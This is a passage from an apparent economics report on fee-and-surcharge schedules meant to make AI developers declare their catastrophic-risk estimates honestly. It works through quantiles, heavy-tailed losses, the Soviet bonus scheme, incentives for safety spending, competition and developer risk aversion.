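If the fee is half a cent per declared dollar (a = 0.5%) and the surcharge is $5 per excess dollar (b = 5), the developer declares the loss that it thinks has a 0.1% chance of being exceeded, which statisticians call a quantile. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) calls a quantity elicitable if some penalty rule makes its true value the forecaster's uniquely best answer. The usual rule that does this for a quantile is a penalty proportional to the error, with different rates for overestimates and underestimates. The fee and surcharge are a scaled version of that rule, apart from a term that depends only on the harm and so can't influence the declaration.

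A quantile can be a poor guide to expected harm, as four developers facing these charges show:

| What the developer believes | Expected harm | Declared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% chance of $10 billion | $20 million | $10 billion |
| 1% chance of $10 billion | $100 million | $10 billion |
| 0.92% chance of $10 billion, 0.08% chance of $1 trillion | $892 million | $10 billion |
| 0.05% chance of $10 trillion | $5 billion | $0 |

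The developer with by far the largest expected harm declares nothing. Declaring $10 trillion would cost it $50 billion in fees. Declaring zero exposes it to a $50 trillion surcharge, but because the probability of a catastrophe is 0.05%, the expected surcharge is only $25 billion. Both figures grow in proportion to the size of the catastrophe, so any developer that puts the chance of one below 0.1% declares zero, however large it would be. This is a serious defect for a regulator concerned with rare and enormous harms.

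The regulator can lower the threshold by raising the surcharge relative to the fee. At b = 50 the developer declares the loss with a 0.01% chance of being exceeded, and the last developer in the table would declare $10 trillion. But developers whose chance of causing a loss is below 0.01% would still declare zero. The regulator could also ask for several losses at once, say those with a 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% chance of being exceeded, and attach a separate fee and surcharge to each. *Constructing elicitable risk measures* (2025) describes this kind of addition as a way to elicit several quantiles together. The regulator would learn much more from three points on the developer's loss curve than from one, but still wouldn't know the curve beyond the last point.

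### Multiplying the whole harm

A legislature might prefer a blunter rule, under which a developer that causes more harm than it declared pays the multiple on all of it. The surcharge is then b·X whenever X exceeds D. Raising the declaration by a dollar still costs a, but now it matters only if the harm falls within that very dollar, in which case the developer escapes the entire surcharge of b·D. If h(D) is the probability density of a harm of size D, the balance is

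b·D·h(D) = a.

The condition no longer includes the chance of exceeding D. What the declaration means now depends on how quickly the developer thinks larger losses become less likely.

The Pareto distribution, a standard model for catastrophic losses, shows how much this matters. Under it, doubling the size of a loss divides the chance of exceeding it by 2 to the power k, where k is the tail index. A low k means a heavy tail, in which huge losses remain fairly likely. For a Pareto tail, D·h(D) equals k·P(X > D), so the developer chooses the D at which

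P(X > D) = a/(k·b).

The next table assumes a 1% chance of a catastrophe and the same a and b as before. Pareto losses start at $10 billion. The last row uses an exponential distribution, which has a much thinner tail, with an average loss of $10 billion.

| Tail | Declaration, surcharge on excess only | Declaration, surcharge on whole harm | Chance of exceeding the whole-harm declaration | Expected harm |
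|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, k = 1.1 | $81.1 billion | $88.5 billion | 0.091% | $1.1 billion |
| Pareto, k = 1.5 | $46.4 billion | $60.8 billion | 0.067% | $300 million |
| Pareto, k = 2 | $31.6 billion | $44.7 billion | 0.050% | $200 million |
| Pareto, k = 3 | $21.5 billion | $31.1 billion | 0.033% | $150 million |
| Exponential | $23.0 billion | $35.8 billion | 0.028% | $100 million |

With the surcharge on excess harm only, every declaration in the table has a 0.1% chance of being exceeded. With the surcharge on the whole harm, that chance varies by a factor of three, and a regulator cannot tell which figure applies unless it already knows the shape of the tail. An error of that size might be tolerable, but the whole-harm rule has no compensating benefit for the regulator. It still leaves the blind spot, because declaring D saves a developer at most b·D, and only if a catastrophe happens,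 so a developer that puts the chance of one below a/b does best by declaring zero. The surcharge also jumps when harm passes the declared amount. The developer in the third row owes no surcharge if it causes exactly the $44.7 billion it declared, but about $224 billion if it causes a dollar more, which gives both sides a strong reason to dispute the damage estimate.

Nobody knows how heavy the tail of AI losses is. *Dark Speculation* (2025) borrows a simple model from insurance, in which harmful events arrive at random and each causes a loss of random size, and notes that even the most basic form of this model requires someone to specify the distribution of losses first. The exponential distribution is one of the simplest choices, but other work points toward heavier tails. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, works out mathematically when random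 fluctuations near a critical threshold would produce heavy-tailed damage, but doesn't measure any losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 paper on AI insurance, reports that incidents per unit of use appear to be falling while the largest losses from single incidents appear to be rising. It also warns that, without much effort to control extreme risks, rare and severe events could come to dominate expected loss.

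Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that no payment rule can get developers to reveal the tail index. Suppose a developer is nearly sure that the tail is thin but gives a one-in-a-million weight to a heavy one. The truthful answer is "heavy", because the heavy tail supplies almost all of the probability of large enough losses. But the developer's expected payment is a weighted average of what it would expect to pay under each tail, so a weight of one in a million hardly changes it. If "thin" is strictly the cheaper answer for a developer that is certain of the thin tail, it stays cheaper when the heavy tail gets a sufficiently small weight, even though the truthful answer is now "heavy". Asking for the developer's entire loss distribution doesn't solve the problem, since Brehmer and Strokorb show that proper scoring rules can fail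 to detect arbitrarily large differences in the tail. Their argument extends to any property with only finitely many possible values, so a regulator can't use payments to find out even whether a developer's expected harm is finite.

### A schedule that reveals expected harm

To learn the expected harm, the regulator has to apply the surcharge to every dollar of harm, from the first, and let the declaration determine the rate. The developer pays a fee f(D) in advance and r(D)·X after harm, where a higher declaration buys a lower rate. If its expected harm is μ, its expected cost is

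f(D) + r(D)·μ.

This depends on the developer's beliefs only through μ, so the size of a possible catastrophe and its probability matter only through their product. For D = μ to be the cheapest declaration for every μ, the slopes have to satisfy

f′(D) = −D·r′(D).

This condition is the same as the truth condition for probabilities, except that expected harm replaces the probability. It is again sufficient as long as the rate falls throughout. No fundamentally different rule would work. According to a theorem of Savage's that Gneiting restates, every sufficiently smooth rule that elicits an average consists of a charge that depends on the forecast, the outcome multiplied by a rate that depends on the forecast, and a term that depends only on the outcome. Compensation to the victims would be the last of these.

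In a simple example, the fee equals the declared expected harm, D, and the rate is ln($10 billion/D). A developer that believes it has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in harm declares $100 million. It pays that amount in advance and owes $4.61 per dollar of harm, or $46.05 billion if the $10 billion harm occurs. These are the figures from the running example, which is the special case in which everyone agrees on the size of the harm. The developer with a 0.05% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, which declared zero under the excess-harm surcharge, now declares $5 billion.

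A developer that sees a 0.001% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm would also declare $100 million, and a government planning for emergencies would want to tell the two cases apart. It could use a schedule for the probability of catastrophe alongside the one for expected harm. If the developer answers both honestly, dividing the expected harm by the probability gives the average size of a catastrophe.

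The expected-harm schedule breaks down if the expected harm is infinite, as in a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1 or less, where losses grow at least as fast as their probabilities shrink. Any positive surcharge rate then makes the expected surcharge infinite, so paying a finite fee to bring the rate to zero always seems worthwhile. In the example, the developer declares the maximum of $10 billion, pays $10 billion and owes no surcharge after a catastrophe. It does this whether it estimates the chance of a catastrophe at 1% or at one in a billion, so the declaration carries no information about that chance. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, point out that many results for losses with finite averages fail or even reverse when the average is infinite. They urge great caution with standard methods wherever an infinite average can't be ruled out.

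Real harm has a ceiling. *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015) studies losses whose range is bounded but so wide that their average can look infinite in the data, and develops a way to estimate the finite average. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) applies the method to pandemic deaths, which cannot exceed the world's population. But a finite average may still depend heavily on where the ceiling is. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a catastrophe, with a minimum loss of $10 billion and a tail index of 0.8. The expected harm is $856 million if losses are capped at $1 trillion, and $2.75 billion if they are capped at $100 trillion. Assuming the higher ceiling would more than triple the developer's declaration, even though the developer has the least evidence about the worst case.

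The excess-harm surcharge is much less sensitive to the ceiling. The developer would declare $178 billion under either ceiling, because the chance of harm exceeding that amount is 0.1% in both cases. Even with no ceiling, declaring an extra dollar has a finite cost and a finite expected saving, although the total expected surcharge is infinite. To avoid infinite totals, a regulator could charge by doublings, for instance $5 million for each doubling of the declared loss above some minimum and $5 billion for each doubling by which the harm exceeds the declaration. The ratio is still one to a thousand, so the developer would declare the same loss. Gneiting gives the general result, which holds for any strictly increasing transformation of the dollar scale whose average is finite.

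### The average loss in the worst cases

A quantile doesn't measure how large losses get beyond it, so a regulator might ask for the average loss in the worst 0.1% of outcomes. Financial regulators and economists call this expected shortfall or conditional value-at-risk. Gneiting showed that no payment rule can elicit an honest report of this average alone.

The reason is that combining two beliefs with the same tail average can change that average without changing the cheapest declaration. Suppose one of a developer's engineers believes there is a 0.2% chance of a $50 billion loss, and another believes there is a 0.05% chance of a $100 billion loss. For both, the worst 0.1% of outcomes averages $50 billion. (For the second, half of those outcomes are losses of $100 billion and half are no loss.) A truthful rule must therefore make $50 billion the cheapest declaration under either belief.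 If the developer gives the two engineers equal weight, its expected cost for any declaration is the average of their expected costs, so $50 billion is still cheapest. But the combined belief is a 0.025% chance of losing $100 billion and a 0.1% chance of losing $50 billion, which makes the average over the worst 0.1% $62.5 billion, so the cheapest declaration is wrong.

Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, found that a regulator can elicit expected shortfall by asking for the quantile at the same time. Their result, which disproved a conjecture in the field, requires finite average losses and a unique quantile. The method works because, under the excess-harm surcharge, a developer that declares its true quantile has an expected cost of exactly *a* times its expected shortfall. In the example with a 1% chance of a Pareto loss and k = 1.5, the worst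 0.1% of outcomes averages $139 billion, and the developer's expected cost is 0.5% of that, or $696 million. Since expected shortfall is thus the average of a payment, and the expected-harm schedule can elicit averages, that schedule can elicit expected shortfall.

The regulator can combine the two by having the developer declare both a quantile D and an expected shortfall S. The developer pays f(S) + r(S)·D in advance and r(S)·(b/a) on each dollar of harm above D. For any positive rate r(S), it minimises its cost by declaring its true quantile. The cost then has the form of an expected-harm schedule with expected shortfall in place of μ, so the developer also declares S truthfully if f′(S) = −S·r′(S). The regulator can't split this into two independent schemes, because r(S) multiplies both the fee on D and the surcharge. Fissler and Ziegel show that no sum of separate penalties for the two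 figures would make both declarations truthful.

A simpler option is for the regulator to set the threshold itself, for example at $10 billion. The average loss among catastrophes above a fixed threshold is a ratio of two averages, and Gneiting shows that such ratios are elicitable. The impossibility arises only because the cut-off for the "worst 0.1%" depends on the developer's own beliefs.

If the regulator is confident that the tail is Pareto, it can also calculate the tail index k from the two declarations, since S/D = k/(k − 1). A ratio of 3 means k = 1.5, and a ratio of 2 means k = 2. This doesn't contradict Brehmer and Strokorb, because the inference relies mostly on the regulator's confidence that the tail is Pareto.

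### The Soviet bonus scheme

The Soviet Union introduced a scheme of this type in 1971 to make factory managers reveal how much their factories could produce. Managers who earned bonuses for beating a target had good reason to understate their capacity to planners. *The new Soviet incentive model* (Weitzman, 1976) describes how the reform let managers choose their own targets and made their bonuses depend on the targets they chose.

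The planners first assign a tentative target ȳ and a tentative bonus B̄. The manager then picks a target ŷ, which changes the planned bonus to

B̂ = B̄ + β·(ŷ − ȳ).

After the factory has produced y, the manager receives

B̂ + α·(y − ŷ) if y is at least ŷ, and B̂ − γ·(ŷ − y) if y falls short.

The coefficients satisfy 0 < α < β < γ. The manager therefore earns less for a unit above the target than for a unit promised and delivered, and loses more for each missing unit than the promise added. The official standards set α at least 30% below β and γ at least 30% above it.

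In one example, the tentative target is 100 units, the bonus is 1,000 roubles, and the coefficients are 7, 10 and 13 roubles per unit. A manager who is certain of producing 120 units receives 1,200 roubles by declaring 120, but 1,140 roubles by declaring either 100 or 140. Managers who are certain of their output always receive the most by declaring it accurately.

When output is uncertain, Weitzman finds that a manager who maximises the average bonus picks the target for which

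P(y ≥ ŷ) = (γ − β)/(γ − α).

With coefficients of 7, 10 and 13, the formula gives a probability of one half, so the manager declares the median. The excess-harm surcharge reverses the scheme by charging for harm instead of rewarding output, with a in place of β, b in place of γ and no reward for causing less harm than declared (α = 0). The formula then gives a probability of 1 − a/b that the harm stays within the declared loss. In a footnote, Weitzman suggested applying the scheme to costs in American government contracts, such as one to build a pilot breeder reactor, where the builder knows far more than the government about the likely cost.

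Weitzman's advice on setting the coefficients also suggests when a regulator would want a quantile. He recommends setting β in proportion to the social value of a promised unit, α to the value of an unexpected one and γ to the cost of a promised unit that fails to arrive. For AI, the fee would equal the cost of keeping one more dollar of emergency relief ready, and the surcharge would equal the extra damage when a dollar of harm occurs with no relief prepared. The developer would then declare the amount of relief the regulator would have prepared if it shared the developer's beliefs. That figure would be useful for sizing a disaster fund, but much less useful for deciding whether to permit the system. Weitzman saw no evidence that Soviet planners had seriously analysed how to set the coefficients.

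Weitzman called the scheme a "clever innovation" and wanted to see how it worked in practice before judging it. His analysis left out one large problem. Planners tend to base next year's targets partly on this year's results, which economists call the ratchet principle, and a manager who expects this has a reason to hide what the factory can do. In the example, declaring 119 units and producing 120 costs the manager 3 roubles this year. If planners base next year's tentative target on the declaration, and the lower declaration reduces that target by even a third of a unit, the manager gains 3.3 roubles next year. Weitzman thought the reform made the problem less serious, because the planners meant to fix all the numbers at the start of each five-year plan. But the instructions contained vague provisions for reassigning targets in extraordinary situations, and the authorities had tinkered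 with earlier bonus schemes.

Later research on the ratchet is mixed. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled how an enterprise weighs higher rewards now against harder targets later. Bhaskar, in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, shows that when both sides are still learning how hard the job is, no intermediate level of effort can be sustained. In laboratory experiments, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, observed substantial ratchet effects, which nearly vanished once they introduced competition in the labour market. Evidence on senior managers is harder to interpret. Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, in *The Ratchet Effect*, use a model to show that earlier tests can detect a ratchet effect where none exists. They propose testing whether past performance changes how difficult managers think their targets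 are, and apply this test to nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019.

An AI developer dealing with a single regulator looks more like the Soviet factory than like an employee who can find another job. It also has little incentive to declare an exact figure. The developer with a 1% chance of a Pareto loss and k = 2 should declare $31.6 billion, but declaring 10% less raises its expected cost by only $1.8 million. If it expects the full figure to lead to higher fees or more inspections next year, at a cost of more than $1.8 million, it will declare less. The regulator could promise to keep the charges fixed for five years, as the Soviet planners did, but if it learned in the first year that a developer feared a trillion-dollar loss, it would be unlikely to wait until the sixth to act.

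## Effects on safety spending and on the decision to build

A developer can declare its risk honestly and still spend too little or too much on reducing it. This report has so far taken the developer's belief p as given, but the developer can lower it by testing for longer, restricting access to the system or hiring more safety staff. How much it spends on these measures depends on how much they reduce its charges. The charges also affect whether it builds the system at all.

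### What a developer saves by lowering its risk

Compensation to victims doesn't influence the declaration, but it does influence safety spending. Let R(d) be everything the developer owes after harm, with compensation and surcharge together. An honest developer then expects to pay

C(p) = f(p) + p·R(p).

As in Savage's general solution, the slope of this expected cost is the amount owed after harm, because the truth condition makes the changes in fee and liability cancel:

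C′(p) = R(p).

A small cut in risk saves R(p) per unit of probability. For example, a developer that would owe $50 billion saves $5 million by lowering its risk by 0.01 percentage points.

Reducing the probability of harm saves society H times the reduction, so the developer has the right incentive to spend on safety only where R(p) = H. Ordinary strict liability meets this condition at every risk level because it charges H whatever the developer declared. But a developer strictly prefers to declare the true risk only if R falls as the declared risk rises, and a falling curve can equal H only once. A schedule that strictly rewards honesty therefore gives the right incentive for safety at one risk level at most.

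At all other levels, the safer developer gets the larger reward for the same improvement. In the running example, ignoring compensation, cutting risk by 0.01 percentage points saves a developer $7.0 million at 0.1% risk, $4.6 million at 1% and $2.3 million at 10%. If the harm is $46 billion, the cut is worth $4.6 million to society in each case, so the developer at 0.1% will overspend on safety and the one at 10% will underspend. A developer at 10% saves more by halving its risk than one at 1% does ($1.3 billion against $246 million), but only about five times as much for removing ten times as much probability.

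Each cut in risk also makes the next one more valuable, which can lead to all-or-nothing choices. Suppose a developer whose risk is 10% can remove each hundredth of a percentage point for $2.7 million. The first step saves only $2.3 million, so it loses money. Going all the way down to 1% costs $2.43 billion and saves $2.74 billion, but a company that approves safety projects one at a time would reject the first step and never get there.

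Halving the risk from 1% to 0.5% lowers the expected fee and surcharge from $560.5 million to $314.9 million, a saving of $245.6 million. The schedule's $10 billion is only a scale, and the real harm may be smaller or larger:

| Harm | Value to society of halving the risk | Developer's saving, fee and surcharge only | Developer's saving with full compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $50 million | $245.6 million | $295.6 million |
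| $100 billion | $500 million | $245.6 million | $745.6 million |

A developer that must compensate every victim in full already has the right incentive to spend on safety, so the surcharge makes it willing to overspend by up to $245.6 million, whatever the harm. With harm of $10 billion, it would spend up to $295.6 million on an improvement worth $50 million. If the developer pays the surcharge but no compensation, perhaps because the losses are too diffuse for anyone to sue over, it spends too much when the harm is $10 billion and too little when it is $100 billion.

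### How much distortion honesty requires

Subtracting a flat sum from every surcharge changes R without changing what developers declare, so the regulator can choose the risk level at which the incentive is right. For example, if developers pay full compensation and the regulator subtracts $46.05 billion from every surcharge, a developer that declares a 1% risk owes exactly the amount of the harm.

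| Declaration | Owed after harm of $100 billion | Owed after harm of $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $123.0 billion | $33.0 billion |
| 1% | $100.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| 10% | $77.0 billion | −$13.0 billion |

This adjustment works fairly well for a harm of $100 billion. The incentive for safety stays within about 23% of the right level across a hundredfold range of risks, and declaring 0.1% instead of 1% still costs a developer $140 million on average. If a developer that declared 10% causes harm, the public would have to pay part of the victims' compensation. For a harm of $10 billion, the adjustment fails, because a developer that declared 10% would receive $13 billion for causing a catastrophe and would gain by making one more likely.

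A smaller scale would reduce the distortion but weaken the incentive for honesty. Under any truthful schedule, the average cost of declaring d when the belief is p is at most the gap between the two probabilities times the gap between R(d) and R(p). To make declaring 0.1% cost $140 million for a developer who believes the risk is 1%, the regulator must separate the two liabilities by at least $15.6 billion. That is a modest share of a $100 billion harm but more than a $10 billion harm, so inducing honest declarations distorts safety spending least where the possible harm is very large.

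### Rebates and the decision to build

A developer deciding whether to build compares the system's benefits with its total expected payments. With a harm of $10 billion, full compensation and the original surcharge, the developer with a 1% risk expects to pay $660.5 million for a system whose expected harm is $100 million. If the system would earn $400 million before these charges and the developer captures all of its benefits, building it would leave society $300 million better off. But the developer would lose $260.5 million, so it doesn't build.

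The regulator can correct this by paying $560.5 million to every developer that builds, whatever it declares. Because the rebate is a flat sum, it doesn't change which declaration is cheapest or how much a developer saves by lowering the risk.

No single rebate suits every developer. A developer at 0.1% expects to pay only $79 million in fee and surcharge, so it would gain $481 million and might build a useless system just to collect the rebate. Restricting the rebate to systems above some size, or with real customers, would limit this abuse. A developer at 10% would pay $2.7 billion too much even with the rebate. For every developer to pay exactly its expected harm, C(p) would have to equal p·H, which is a straight line, and that again means setting R equal to H and giving up the strict incentive for honesty.

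If five developers pay their fees into a pool and split it equally, each gets back a fifth of its own fee. This lowers the effective fee by 20% but leaves the surcharge unchanged, so a developer that believes its risk is 1% declares 1.25%. The regulator can avoid this by giving each developer a share of only the other four developers' fees.

A rebate also returns money that governments may want to spend on something else. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives three reasons to tax AI: to correct harmful activity, to redistribute AI's costs and gains, and to pay for regulators. Returning the fees still corrects harmful activity but gives up most of the redistribution and the funding for regulators. But the paper also warns that AI taxes can reduce innovation and push activity into other jurisdictions, and a developer charged several times its expected harm has a strong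 reason to leave.

### Safety work and new evidence after the declaration

Developers do much of their safety work after the point at which they would declare their risk. Once a developer has declared d and paid the fee, it owes R(d) if harm occurs, whatever it does next, so each further unit of risk it removes lowers its expected liability by R(d). A developer that plans ahead chooses its safety spending and its declaration together. Whatever it spends, it still expects to pay least if it honestly declares the risk that will remain.

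The declaration does affect whether the developer carries out its plan. Leaving compensation aside, a developer that has declared 1% saves $230.3 million if it then halves its risk. If it has declared 0.5%, the same work saves $264.9 million. If the work costs $240 million, only the developer that declared 0.5% will do it. A low declaration therefore commits a developer to more care, even if the declaration was dishonest, while a high one buys relief from liability that weakens care, as insurance can.

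New evidence may change a developer's honest estimate after it has made its declaration. Suppose a developer declares 1% and then finds a flaw that raises its estimate to 3%. If it can amend the declaration by paying the difference in fees, it will do so, because amending costs $200 million and cuts the surcharge by $10.99 billion, an expected saving of $329.6 million at the new estimate. If the evidence instead lowers its estimate to 0.3%, amending adds $36.1 million to the expected surcharge, so the developer will amend only if the regulator refunds the $70 million difference in fees. Without refunds, the regulator would learn when estimates rise but not when they fall, leaving some declarations out of date.

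If amendments are free, a developer that can't cause harm until it releases its system would declare zero risk during development and pay for a real declaration just before release. To prevent this, the regulator could collect a fee each month for that month's risk and set the surcharge by the declaration in force when the harm occurs. Each month would then have its own schedule, under which the developer does best by declaring truthfully and gains nothing by waiting.

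Under a monthly scheme, a developer that sees a catastrophe coming could raise its declaration to 100%. At the charges of the running example, it would pay $10 billion and avoid a surcharge of $46 billion. This saving gives the developer a reason to warn of the catastrophe. Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, find that the best contract rewards warnings in a similar way when a manager privately learns how likely a project is to succeed. A manager who warns of failure earns less than one whose project succeeds, but more than one whose project fails without warning. The saving also weakens the incentive to take care beforehand, because a developer that expects to see trouble coming expects to pay $10 billion rather than $46 billion. A notice period before amendments take effect would limit this problem, but it would also weaken the incentive to warn at the last moment.

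### Reports that someone can check

Levitt and Snyder also show the conflict between honesty and effort from the employer's side. Their manager first chooses high or low effort, which the employer can't see, and then learns the chance of success and reports it. Both sides care only about average payments, and the employer must pay at least a minimum wage. If the employer can't cancel the project, the cheapest contract that elicits high effort doesn't tie pay to the report. A contract that does so lets the manager choose among several bonuses for success. The employer does better by offering only the largest bonus, because that costs less and rewards effort more.

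For AI, this favours plain strict liability, with the developer also asked to declare its risk. The developer owes H after harm whatever it declares, so it has no financial reason either to lie or to tell the truth. Levitt and Snyder's result requires the manager to be honest when indifferent, but an AI developer is unlikely to be indifferent, since declaring a high risk brings inspections and bad press. The surcharge then has to be steep enough to outweigh this incentive to understate the risk, and making it any steeper distorts safety spending without making the declaration more honest.

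The result changes once the employer acts on bad news. If it cancels projects with poor prospects, it never sees how they would have turned out, and success becomes weaker evidence of effort. Levitt and Snyder conclude that the employer should commit to continuing some projects that it expects to lose money. If it can't commit to this, it may do better not to ask for warnings. A regulator that shuts down risky systems faces part of this problem, because a developer that expects to be shut down at either 30% or 20% risk gains nothing by reducing the risk from 30% to 20%. But a shutdown costs a developer its expected profits, whereas the manager of a cancelled project still receives a bonus, so fear of a shutdown may encourage care. The argument for leniency also concerns projects just below break-even, where cancelling gains little, so it does not support tolerating a system whose expected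 harm far exceeds its benefits.

Self-reporting rules seem at first to avoid the conflict. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) models people who decide whether to commit a harmful act, knowing that the authorities may examine them and will fine them if they are found guilty. The authorities can charge anyone who confesses a fine equal to the expected fine for staying silent. Guilty people then confess, deterrence doesn't change, and the authorities save the cost of examining those who confessed. For example, if an AI developer has skipped a required safety test and faces a 20% chance of a $500 million fine, the regulator could charge it $100 million for confessing.

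In Kaplow and Shavell's model, inducing honest reports doesn't weaken deterrence, because an examination reveals what the person did. The penalty for lying keeps reports honest, so the fine for confessing can be set to deter the act. A regulator of self-declared risk can't examine a belief, so it has to use R(d) for both purposes. Kaplow and Shavell extend their result to acts that cause harm only some of the time, but in that version people report harm after it has happened, such as a factory reporting a discharge of pollutants. Self-reporting can also keep its advantage when examinations make mistakes.

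Their scheme therefore suits facts that an inspector can establish, such as failed tests, security breaches and missing safeguards. It could also help with the declaration itself. If inspectors sometimes find a company's internal risk estimates, a penalty for declaring something different could provide part of the incentive for honesty, so R could be flatter, though companies might respond by recording fewer estimates. When acts differ in severity, Kaplow and Shavell would most often examine people who report having done nothing wrong, which suggests inspecting companies that declare low risk most often. They also list reasons why people fail to report, including that penalty reductions are too small, that people underestimate the chance of being caught, and that they don't know what they have done. Such ignorance would be common among developers, since many dangerous properties of a system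 are found only when someone tests for them.

### Competition and supply chains

The analysis so far has assumed a single developer that bears all the cost of safety and has no rivals. In practice, one company often builds a general model and others adapt it. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model one general provider that invests in safety first and one specialist that adds to it. The two companies share revenue, which rises with the final level of safety, and each company's costs rise with the square of its investment. They prove that a minimum standard can make the product less safe if it applies only to the specialist and is set below the level of safety the market would have reached without it.

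Their formulas show why. If all the cost and revenue parameters equal one and the companies split the revenue evenly, each contributes 0.25 without regulation, and safety reaches 0.5. If the regulator requires the specialist to reach 0.49, the provider can invest nothing, because the specialist still earns a small profit by doing all the work. The specialist does only what is required, so safety falls to 0.49. The provider's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, and the specialist's falls almost to zero. Minimum standards for both companies, set slightly above what each would have done without regulation, instead raise safety and both profits, because each company can then rely on the other's contribution.

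Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider and several competing firms downstream, and finds that minimum standards at either level never reduce overall safety. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to their simplified costs and to their not modelling competition and bargaining directly. In Tsoy's model, downstream firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit, while the provider may invest too little because it isn't fully paid for the benefits it creates. Higher fines for accidents raise safety investment but reduce profits, which may slow adoption. The model assumes perfect enforcement and similar firms, and covers frequent, lower-impact errors such as toxic output or bad advice, not catastrophic risk.

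This kind of backfiring depends on a standard that lets a company stop reducing risk once it has met it. Under a declaration schedule, every further cut in risk saves the company money, so it always has a reason to continue, unless the regulator also permits every system declared below, say, 1%. The finding that a provider is tempted to leave safety to others applies more readily to a declaration schedule. Judging by both models, charging only the company that deploys a system would be a mistake. Tsoy's finding on fines also fits the result that safety spending rises with R. But a model of everyday accidents can't show how strongly companies would respond to a charge they would almost never have to pay.

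Rivalry between developers may justify charging more than the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a company that delays a release for further testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors. Suppose a delay would halve a developer's risk from 1% to 0.5% but lose it $400 million in profits to a rival. With a harm of $10 billion and full compensation, the delay would save the developer only $295.6 million, so it releases without delay. But the rival's gain offsets much of the developer's loss, so the delay may cost society far less than $400 million, perhaps less than the $50 million reduction in expected harm. Setting R well above H could correct for this rivalry. It could also backfire if customers moved to a more dangerous system, especially one from a country without the scheme.

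*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates three forces in a race between AI companies: how heavily they discount the future, the harm they impose on others, and the contest for first place. A surcharge acts directly on the harm to others and only indirectly on the contest for first place. The paper also summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms share the danger of a common disaster. In that model, the firms can keep racing indefinitely if the risk is low but not if it is high, and they find it harder to hold back when their capabilities are hidden from each other. Rivals would learn something about each other's risks from declarations, but little about each other's capabilities.

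Companies may also weigh these forces differently from the developers in the models. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that falling behind competitors is probably the most salient threat to survival for many AI firms, because liability for extreme events is rare and uncertain. A developer that thinks this way will give a 1% chance of owing $46 billion less weight than its expected cost of $460.5 million, and will spend less on safety than C′(p) = R(p) implies.

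## Why risk-averse developers declare too much

A company that would struggle to survive a $46 billion bill may worry far more about a 1% chance of owing it than about paying the average cost, $460.5 million, for certain. Economists call a company risk averse if an extra dollar is worth more to it after a catastrophe has taken much of its money than in an ordinary year. A truthful schedule makes honesty the best choice only for a developer that values a dollar equally in both situations, and a risk-averse developer declares a higher risk than it believes.

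### The odds a developer declares

Let u(W) be the value to the developer of owning W. The slope u′(W), known as marginal utility, is the value of one more dollar, and risk aversion means that this slope falls as W grows. Suppose the developer owns A, and the fee and surcharge fall due in the same period. (A surcharge that comes years later weighs less, which lowers the declaration.) The developer picks the d that maximises

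(1 − p)·u(A − f(d)) + p·u(A − f(d) − L(d)).

If it raises d slightly, it pays f′(d) more when no harm occurs. When harm does occur, it pays the same extra fee but saves −L′(d) in surcharge. Under the truth condition f′(d) = −d·L′(d), its net saving after harm is f′(d)·(1 − d)/d. At the best declaration, the loss and the saving balance once the developer has weighted each by its probability and by the value of a dollar at that point. The f′(d) cancels, which leaves

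d/(1 − d) = [p/(1 − p)] × [marginal utility after harm ÷ marginal utility without harm].

A developer declares odds of harm equal to the odds it believes, multiplied by the ratio of its marginal utility of money after harm to its marginal utility without harm. For a risk-neutral developer, the ratio is one, so it declares the odds it believes. A surcharge leaves a risk-averse developer poorer after harm, when extra money is worth more to it, so its ratio is above one and it declares too much risk. It overdeclares as a form of insurance, paying more in extra fees than it saves on average through a lower surcharge.

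Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, derive an equivalent condition for every proper scoring rule with a yes-or-no event. In their basic model, risk-averse people report probabilities closer to 50% than they believe, because a report of 50% pays the same whether or not the event happens. In the running example, the surcharge reaches zero only at a declaration of 100%, so risk aversion raises every declaration.

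A regulator could move that neutral point by subtracting a flat sum from every surcharge. The distortion disappears if the developer owes nothing in total after harm, including compensation. But the amount owed after harm also gives the developer its incentive to spend on safety. Any schedule that makes a catastrophe expensive for a risk-averse developer will therefore lead it to overstate the risk.

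### Equal beliefs, unequal declarations

With logarithmic utility, u(W) = ln W, a developer that loses half its assets values a dollar twice as much as before. The ratio in the formula is therefore assets without harm divided by assets after harm. Take a developer with $200 billion that believes the risk is 1%. If it declares 1.28%, it pays a fee of $128 million and faces a surcharge of $43.6 billion. Harm would then leave it with $156.3 billion, so the ratio is 1.28, as the formula requires for that declaration. A developer with $60 billion and the same belief would do best to declare 2.55%, and harm would leave it with only $23.1 billion.

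The table shows what three developers declare when each believes the risk is 1%. In the third column, they must also pay victims $10 billion that no insurer covers. The last column leaves out compensation but squares the ratio, which doubles the developer's risk aversion relative to its wealth.

| Assets | Fee and surcharge only | With $10 billion of compensation | Twice the risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
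| $1 trillion | 1.05% | 1.06% | 1.10% |
| $200 billion | 1.28% | 1.36% | 1.58% |
| $60 billion | 2.55% | 3.56% | 4.32% |

Compensation leads the developer to declare a higher risk because it makes the developer poorer in the same case where the surcharge is due. Lost customers and a collapsing share price would have the same effect.

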